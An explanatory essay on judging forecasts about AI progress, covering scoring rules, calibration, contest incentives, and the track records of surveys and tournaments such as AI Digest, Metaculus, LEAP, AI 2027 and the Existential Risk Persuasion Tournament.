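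Scoring forecasts at a fixed time before settlement can make a forecaster seem able to tell which events will happen when she can't. Suppose Zoe knows only how much to lower her forecasts as time runs out. One month before the deadline, she gives 2.7% to every event that hasn't happened. Questions that resolve no all settle at the deadline, so their scored forecasts are all 2.7%. Questions that resolve yes settle throughout the two years, and Zoe's forecasts a month before those events average 24%. Her ROC area is almost 1, although on any given day she can't tell one open question from another. Her forecasts also look far too low. Leaving out events in the first month, they average 11%, while 39% of the events happened.

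Real forecasters get other news, and not every question has this form, so the effect will usually be smaller. But it could affect both the Metaculus figures by time before settlement and the Good Judgment analysis of forecasts 30 days before settlement. Counting days from the question's opening or back from its deadline avoids the effect.

Only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, the public benchmark for AI forecasters, have settled. According to Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, these are mostly the ones with the shortest lead times.

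### Voided questions

Organisers usually void a question if they can't determine the answer, and analysts then drop it. In Le's data, 98.6% of Kalshi contracts past their closing date had a definite outcome, but only 94.1% of political ones did.

Voiding questions at random only makes a record smaller, but voiding unclear cases distorts calibration if they are mostly near-misses or disputed successes. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on 100 questions about AI, and 60 of the events happen by any sensible reading. If the organisers void ten of those because the wording didn't anticipate how the AI would succeed, the record has 50 yes answers out of 90, and the forecaster's 60% looks more than four percentage points too high. Publishing the voided questions with their last forecasts would let others check how much the voiding affects the result.

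### Contests that reward only the winner

A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters care about their own average score, but most contests reward rank. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens. By her own estimate, that raises her chance of winning to 80%, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18. Her record would look like Cleo's, even if her private beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

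Some contestants plan for this. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle said he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must do as well as the truth. They pick the winner by lottery instead. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is 50% plus half the amount by which their Brier score beats the other's. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she says 95%.

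A single lottery barely favours the better forecaster. With many events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The more events there are, the more likely the best forecaster is to win. But under this scheme, forecasters are guaranteed to do best by reporting honestly only if learning how one event turned out wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, and that is often not the case for AI milestones.

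In the Good Judgment Project, top-ranked forecasters earned the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. Satopää and colleagues suspect that such rewards explain why superforecasters pushed their last forecasts on each question too close to zero. About ten days before a question was settled, the superforecasters' average forecast fell below the base rate of change, while the average for ordinary teams stayed above it.

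The suggested reason for exaggerating is a better chance of finishing first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance might say 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the score improves from 0.0025 to 0.000025, and many such small gains could lift the forecaster to first place. If it does happen, the score worsens from 0.90 to 0.99. By the forecaster's own beliefs, exaggerating worsens the expected score from 0.0475 to 0.0495, which may seem worthwhile.

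Satopää and colleagues say they can't be sure of this explanation, and their figures support it only weakly. Of the events that superforecasters gave an average chance below 5% five days before settlement, 1% happened, which is what calibrated forecasts averaging 1% would produce. None of the events that ordinary trained teams put below 5% happened, so those teams may have been too cautious. The drop below the base rate could also come partly from measuring time back from settlement, which made Zoe's correct forecasts look far too low. To find out whether the superforecasters were exaggerating, researchers would need to compare the forecasts they make when they are rewarded for rank with those they make when each is paid for their own score.

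## Forecasts of benchmark scores, revenues and dates

Most forecasts about AI are numbers or dates, such as the best score on a benchmark by December, a company's revenue next year, or the year a milestone is reached. A complete forecast gives a probability to every possible value, but forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and sometimes a range they are 80% or 90% sure will contain the outcome.

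Forecasts of numbers and dates can have faults similar to those of yes-or-no forecasts. Forecasters are directionally biased if outcomes keep landing on the same side of their medians, and overconfident if their ranges are too narrow. They discriminate well if their medians are higher for the quantities that turn out higher. When the quantities have different units, they discriminate well if they predict the most growth for the quantities that grow most.

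### Two forecasters with the same medians

Suppose Amir and Bea forecast the best score on each of ten benchmarks and give the same medians. Amir thinks every score within 10 percentage points of the median is equally likely and anything further away is impossible, so his 80% range extends 8 points in each direction. Bea thinks the same of scores within 30 points, so her 80% range extends 24. Five outcomes land above the medians, by 2, 6, 12, 18 and 25 points, and the other five land below by the same amounts.

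The medians are off by 12.6 points on average, with no directional bias. The two forecasters differ only in their ranges. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome, and for 80% ranges it should be about 80%. Bea's ranges contain eight of the ten outcomes and Amir's contain four. If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain four or fewer outcomes only 0.6% of the time. They would contain six or fewer 12% of the time, so ten questions are enough to detect only severe overconfidence.

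Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" on eight of ten benchmarks and gives ranges that are certain to miss on the other two will have a coverage of exactly 80%.

The histogram of outcome percentiles uses more of the forecast. An outcome's percentile is the probability the forecaster gave to values at or below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) describes this even spread as the most widely used criterion of calibration for such forecasts. Bea's percentiles are 8, 20, 30, 40, 47, 53, 60, 70, 80 and 92, which is close to even. Amir has three outcomes at 0, three at 100 and four in between. Overconfidence produces tall bars at both ends, as it does for Amir, while ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

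Directional bias makes the histogram lopsided. If all ten outcomes had been above Bea's medians by the same distances as before, her coverage would still be 80%, but every percentile would be above 50.

Even a flat histogram doesn't show discrimination, because someone who copies the distribution of past scores for every benchmark can have perfectly even percentiles.

### The continuous ranked probability score

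A numerical forecast can be treated as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts. Will the score be at most 50%? At most 51%? The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores over all such thresholds. If F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 for those below it. Lower is better, the score is strictly proper, and it has the same units as the outcome. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, it equals the absolute error when a forecaster gives a single number with no range.

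For forecasts like Amir's and Bea's, which spread the probability evenly over h points on each side of the median, an outcome that misses the median by d points scores

h/6 + d²/(2h) if d is at most h
d − h/3 if d is larger.

When the outcome is 2 points from the median, Amir scores 1.9 and Bea 5.1. When it is 25 points away, Amir scores 21.7 and Bea 15.4. Over the ten benchmarks, Amir averages 10.1 and Bea 8.8. Amir does better whenever the outcome lands within 10 points of the median, so a single question is weak evidence of whose ranges are more sensible.

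The logarithmic score would be infinite for Amir, because he gave zero probability to six of the outcomes. The CRPS accounts for how near his forecasts came to the outcomes. But no proper score is a good test of how forecasters treat extreme values. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution of outcomes, some forecast has almost the best possible expected score yet treats the extremes quite differently from that distribution. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that someone's probability of an enormous jump in AI capabilities is accurate.

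Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split the average score in the familiar way:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The terms come from comparing the forecasts with corrected versions of them and with a base rate, as in Siegert's interpretation of Murphy's formula. Here, the base rate is the distribution of all the outcomes.

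Finding the correction is difficult because two distributions are rarely identical. Murphy's method of grouping identical forecasts therefore fails, as it does when every stated probability is different. Arnold and colleagues extend isotonic regression to whole distributions. If one forecast is higher than another at every percentile, its corrected version can't be lower than the other's at any percentile. Analysts can also correct the probabilities at each threshold separately, but that doesn't test the forecast as a whole.

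Such flexible corrections need long records. For a short record on AI, a rougher method is to shift all the medians by one amount, multiply all the widths by one factor, and see how much the score improves. Amir's medians need no shift. Tripling his widths gives Bea's forecasts. The best factor is 2.6, which would improve his average score from 10.1 to 8.7. This method requires quantities on the same scale, because an average of dollars and percentage points is meaningless.

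### Scoring a date before the event has happened

A forecast of the year an event will happen may stay open for decades, and scoring only the events that have already happened would bring back the early-settlement problem.

The logarithmic score can grade forecasts of an event's date even if the event hasn't happened yet. If it has happened, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or, for exact dates, the probability density) the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If it hasn't, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to it happening after today. Suppose a milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. A forecaster who gave it a 60% chance of arriving by then scores −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and one who gave it 10% scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Waghmare and Ziegel report that this rule is proper, while several popular adaptations of other scores are not.

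For example, Bea thinks a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in the first year, 30% in the second and 30% later. Her probabilities that it arrives by the end of the first and second years are therefore 40% and 70%. After one year, the organisers add up her Brier scores for every deadline whose answer they know. If the milestone has arrived, they know both answers, but if it hasn't, they know only the first. Her 70% can affect her score only when the answer is yes, so she does best to report 100% instead. This lie lowers her expected total from 0.276 to 0.240, which is an improvement because lower Brier scores are better.

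The organisers can prevent this by scoring only the deadlines that have passed, even for events that have already happened. This amounts to computing the CRPS only up to the date of scoring, which rewards honesty about the near future but leaves the forecast for later dates unscored.

Forecasters often change their dates in the meantime. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports another small move towards earlier dates. Revisions can't replace a score. But if a forecaster's revisions all went the same way, outsiders could predict the next one, which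 would suggest the earlier forecasts had left out something foreseeable. A shift in a group's median is harder to interpret, since different people may have answered each time.

### What the medians showed in 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The survey ran from 30 November to 20 January and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

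Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, with a score of 1 for matching an expert's solution. The other four test software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking (Cybench), everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). Two more questions asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents could add an 80% range to each answer.

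| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Revenue | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 57.7% of 111 |
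| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Four of the five benchmark outcomes were above the median forecast, though two only just. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast, so respondents weren't simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI's advance. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, described her forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

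The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled when the survey combined the two groups.

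Whether the median forecasts identified the benchmarks that would improve most depends on the starting scores used. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the correlation between expected and actual gains is −0.2 with the starting scores in the table. It rises to 0.9 with the scores OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, because the expected and actual gains on those two are then both smaller. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count o3's SWE-bench score because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem. Four benchmarks are too few to establish how well respondents could tell which ones would improve most.

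The revenue error also depends on the starting point. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from the later figure would have given $22 billion, and the outcome would have exceeded the forecast by 40% instead of 90%. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 from the later figure, and few respondents seem to have expected growth that fast.

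None of this shows whether respondents were overconfident. Two people with a median of $16 billion might have given different ranges, one from $12 billion to $20 billion and the other from $8 billion to $40 billion. The outcome was outside the first range and inside the second, but their medians would be identical.

### What individual ranges showed

The last column of the table shows how often the 80% ranges contained the outcome. For the five benchmarks combined, the share was 81%, very close to the intended 80%. It was 58% for revenue and 77% over all seven quantities.

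That is a better record than people usually achieve, but it rests on only seven outcomes. All 149 ranges for RE-Bench were tested against the same outcome, which was close to the median forecast. Even ranges that are far too narrow would often contain an outcome that close. Amir's range, for example, would contain an outcome 2 points from his median. The FrontierMath outcome was even closer to the median forecast, but nearly a quarter of the ranges missed it. Some of the ranges that missed probably came from people who answered before o3. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

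One survey gave evidence of overconfidence before any answers were known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of them, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Three months later, Carlini (2025) reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* that, on a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half would miss whatever the answer turned out to be.

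If everyone's 90% ranges were calibrated, people would miss on 10% of the questions on average. Questions that at least half of them missed could therefore make up no more than a fifth of a long list, because otherwise the average would exceed 10%. A single question like the one about programming contests could be bad luck, but Carlini says that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, which would be very unlikely if the ranges were calibrated.

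The argument applies to the group and doesn't identify which members were overconfident. The outcome may still fall inside the ranges of half the readers, including some whose ranges were wide enough. The argument also doesn't show a direction of error, since people who expected too much and people who expected too little both contributed to the scatter.

Carlini's readers gave ranges for events two to five years away, while the AI Digest respondents forecast about one year ahead. The two groups may also have differed in experience with such questions. The results are compatible if people can judge how uncertain next year's benchmark scores are but underestimate how quickly uncertainty grows after that.

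### Opposite biases in the AI Progress Tournament

An older record has many more outcomes. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy and settlement dates from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had settled. Prieto's review (Open Philanthropy, 2023) uses the weighted Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

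Prieto calculated the percentile of every outcome, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. Together, the 69 percentiles were compatible with an even spread, so they showed no sign of an overall bias. Within categories, however, forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' market values, but chance could explain that.

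These opposite biases cancelled, so a correction fitted to all 69 questions would have left the medians roughly unchanged and helped neither group. But splitting the record leaves few outcomes in each category, and a common cause could link them, as with the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus.

The forecasts also showed a sign of overconfidence. More than half of the outcomes below the median were also below the 10th percentile, compared with a fifth in a calibrated record. If half of all outcomes were below the median, then more than a quarter of all outcomes were below the 10th percentile, instead of a tenth. The test Prieto used for an even spread could easily miss this, because with 69 outcomes it detects a departure only when the share of outcomes below some percentile is wrong by about 16 percentage points.

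The tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. On this version of the score, higher is better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which is better than it may sound, because even someone who knows the exact odds can score below zero. For example, a forecast that gives the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread over the 11 possible sums only two times in three.

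The comparison with other topics doesn't separate the forecasters' skill from the difficulty of the questions, and Prieto doubted that some questions measured AI progress at all. The computing questions included one on the world's top supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the record mostly covers an earlier period of AI.

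### Expert forecasts that events overtook within weeks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI researchers, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

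The hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the report points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so an error that looks large in percentage terms is a difference of about three problems. It is in the same direction as the error the panellists' predecessors made in the institute's 2022 tournament. If each problem were an independent trial, a score of 33% would have a standard error of 12 points. The question also asks for the best score by any model, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. A forecaster who predicts how capable models will be without allowing for this will tend to forecast too low.

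The panel was not unanimous either. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so the median's failure was not everyone's.

A survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 collected forecasts of how long a software task AI models would be able to complete reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time it takes human experts. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

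That already exceeded the public's median. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by less than 10% in the remaining seven months, after doubling in less than three weeks. The experts probably expected too little progress, but the question is open until the end of the year. Some respondents may have answered after METR's announcement.

Overconfidence is easier to test when panellists give quartiles. For company value per employee at top AI companies in 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. Over many questions, half of the outcomes should fall between a well-calibrated forecaster's quartiles. But the institute's figures are medians of the panellists' answers, so an analyst needs each person's quartiles to find out who is overconfident.

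The panel's AGI question combines a probability with a date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the quartiles for the year are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying the two parts gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and an overall median near 2058, although this treats the separate medians as one person's beliefs. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, this combined forecast will have a logarithmic score of 0.22 for its first 13 years.

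The panel's opinion will settle this question, so panellists have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. Such wording can also confuse readers. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this type after readers objected.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might advance to superhuman ability. It contains many numbers but gives a single path, with no range around it. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore measures the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that progress has matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it has been half as fast.

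The overall figure was about 65%. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slow measures. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion.

The total depends on how the analyst weights the predictions. Averages that give each category equal weight range from 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because it considers computing power a less direct sign of progress. That argument is reasonable, but the group made this choice after the results were known.

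In one case, even the forecast was unclear. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the forecasting group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The horizon therefore grew either slightly faster or much slower than forecast, depending on which path the group had predicted.

Pace measures directional bias and speed, but not overconfidence, which depends on the range of outcomes the forecasters had in mind. A single forecast path doesn't include that range. A multiplier of 0.65 would be unremarkable if they had given a range of 0.5 to 1.2, but a serious failure if they had given 0.9 to 1.1.

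A low multiplier also doesn't mean that the authors were worse forecasters than others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three members of the group came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. These are only the staff who chose to publish their names with their forecasts, so lower-ranked colleagues may be missing.

### Errors in the measured outcome

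All these methods treat the outcome as known, but benchmark results change when researchers find mistakes or rewrite tasks. A forecast can then look wrong because of errors or changes in the benchmark.

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. One extra success raises the success rate on those tasks by about seven percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measured horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

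In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted a horizon of five hours could then have been judged against an outcome of four. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals a little over a month of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that many other reasonable choices would also lower recent 50% horizons, while often raising 80% horizons. Most of these alternatives give results within METR's very wide margins of error, and the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method. The gap between 3.1 hours and the experts' 3.4 is far too small for us to learn much about the experts from it.

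The AI Digest outcomes have similar problems. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to 13. The coverage figure may still be based on the older result. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, while people could still submit forecasts. The RE-Bench outcome comes from five of its seven tasks, although the question covered all seven.

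Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept SWE-bench Verified scores near 80%, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests a higher rate. Of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed those and solved the rest would score about 84%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The median forecast of 88% may have been too high partly because respondents trusted the benchmark.

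Epoch AI's corrected FrontierMath set, published in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. How much those errors affected earlier scores is unclear. If half of them had caused the benchmark to reject right answers, a model that could solve 52% of the problems would have scored 41%. The median forecast of 40% would then have been within a point of the published score but 12 points below the model's ability.

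Random measurement errors make forecasters look overconfident. Suppose Cora's forecasts of models' true ability are calibrated, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so her 80% ranges extend 7.7 points in each direction. If the benchmark adds random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the published scores will vary around her medians with a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and only 56% of her ranges will contain the published score. Errors that all go one way will instead look like directional bias in her forecasts.

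Forecasters predicting a published number should widen their ranges to allow for this. Organisers can help by naming the version of the benchmark that will settle the question and keeping its tasks fixed. If the number is later corrected, analysts can score the forecasts against both the original and corrected outcomes. If a forecaster looks biased or overconfident against only one of them, the measurement may be at fault.

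## Whether a short-run record supports long-run AI forecasts

It may take decades to learn whether forecasts of when AI will match people at most work, or of whether it will cause a catastrophe this century, were right. Until then, the only track record available is how the same forecasters did on shorter-term questions. A 2022 tournament asked people about both the near and the distant future, partly to find out whether success on near-term questions is evidence of success on long-term ones.

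### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes the idea behind such tournaments, which is to keep scoring people on short-run accuracy while looking for ways to advance long-run debates that tend to stall. The institute recruited 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

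*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides debated before forecasting again. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive arguments. Even so, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports large disagreements between the two groups and "minimal convergence" over the tournament.

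By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions it counts. The 38 questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. That September the institute published a report on the accuracy of the forecasts, summarized in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Four results that surprised both groups

Three of the AI questions were about the best language model scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

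| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The institute doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated these probabilities. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of one exact score would be tiny. The calculations here therefore use the most natural interpretation, that each figure is the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened.

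If the four results were independent, we can multiply the probabilities each group gave them. This gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, so the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

The four results favour the experts much less if they all depended on the overall pace of AI. If any pace fast enough for Olympiad gold also guaranteed the three benchmark results, the chance of all four equals the chance of gold, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Someone who started with equal trust in the two sets of probabilities would end up putting 79% of their trust in the experts' set, compared with 98% if the four results were independent. The same kinds of model produced all four results, so the ratio of 4 to 1 is probably closer to the truth.

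Both ratios compare the groups only with each other, so a group can do better than the other and still be badly calibrated. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster should give an average probability of 50% to progress at least as fast as what happened. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time. If one common cause put all four outcomes at the same percentile, those probabilities would be about 25% and 10%. The experts' record would then be unremarkable, and the superforecasters' record would be poor but not strong evidence of bad calibration.

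### Ignorance, narrow ranges or a single surge

One explanation is that the superforecasters knew less about AI. They may not have known how quickly language models were improving, or which techniques researchers had yet to try. Their median forecasts would then have been too low, and they would have had trouble telling which benchmarks AI systems would soon beat. This explanation is somewhat less likely because they spent months debating experts, who could have supplied the missing facts. But people outside a field often can't tell which facts are important.

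Another possibility is that the participants' medians were reasonable guesses in 2022 but their ranges were too narrow. The tournament's other AI questions offer some support. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that an estimate of how much computing a dollar buys already lay outside the participants' 90% range. It also describes their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 as already inaccurate. A record cost can only rise, so that forecast must have been too low. But narrow ranges alone should produce misses in both directions. If four questions were independent and the forecasts had no directional bias, all four outcomes would exceed the medians only one time in 16.

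The superforecasters may also have been unlucky. If a single surge in progress drove all four results, they made one mistake instead of four, just as Tara's twenty milestones amounted to one test of her judgment about the pace of AI. This doesn't fully excuse the forecast, because someone who gives Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance can't have given more than 2.3% to a surge that would make gold certain, or more than 4.6% to one that would make it 50% likely. The surge did happen, so either an event with a chance of a few per cent occurred or they should have given it a higher chance.

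Later forecasts could help show whether forecasters were unlucky or made a lasting mistake, because a one-off surge in progress shouldn't keep surprising people. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, while the institute's newer expert panel seems to have underestimated progress again. Those respondents had already seen ChatGPT, so their forecasts only partly show what people should have known in 2022.

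### More knowledge or wider forecasts

The experts gave higher probabilities to all four results, but they may not have known more about AI. Forecasters who spread their probability over a wider range will look better whenever something surprising happens.

Suppose both groups' forecasts for MATH were bell curves with the same median. The experts gave a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%, so the experts' curve would have to be about 1.7 times as wide. The experts' advantage of 2.3 to 1 would then fall to about 1.05 to 1 if we compared the probabilities the groups gave to the actual score alone. This comparison is fairer for a numerical forecast because it penalises a forecaster for spreading probability over scores that didn't occur. If the curves had equal widths and the experts' median was higher, their advantage on this measure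 would be about 1.75 to 1.

The gap on QuALITY is harder to explain by width alone. With equal medians, the experts' curve would have to be about five times as wide as the superforecasters' to produce 43.5% and 20.1% respectively. More likely, the experts' median was higher and so closer to the outcome. These calculations are rough because each published figure combines many people's forecasts. An average of 21.4% could come from experts who all had wide ranges, or from a group split between some who expected rapid progress and others who thought it almost impossible.

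Even a higher median isn't proof of knowledge. On the tournament's climate questions, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were further from the outcome. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If specialists tend to expect a lot from their technology, they would do well when progress is fast and badly when it is slow, in AI as much as in climate technology.

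To settle the matter, researchers would need each participant's full range for every resolved AI question, including those on which progress was slow. They could widen every superforecaster's ranges by a factor estimated from the other questions and see whether the experts still scored better. If the gap disappeared, it was mostly a difference in confidence. They could also check whether the experts had predicted the largest gains for the benchmarks that gained most. Neither wide ranges nor general optimism would produce that match. This check needs some slower progress for comparison, so researchers can't run it on four results that all came in high.

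### The other settled questions

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance. The experts did better on AI, so they must have done worse on other subjects.

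Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two formulas that required no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

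The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions also make it hard to tell good forecasters apart. If nearly everyone gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance and none occurs, nearly everyone gets the same excellent score. The near tie between experts and superforecasters is therefore weaker evidence of equal skill than it would be with more varied questions.

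Failing to beat a trend is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the record to support long-run AI forecasts. Those forecasts depend heavily on predicting when a trend will speed up or stop, and a forecaster who can't improve on the trend over two or three years has not shown they can do that.

### Why a correlation near zero is weak evidence

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently lower estimates, readers would have had some reason to prefer those estimates.

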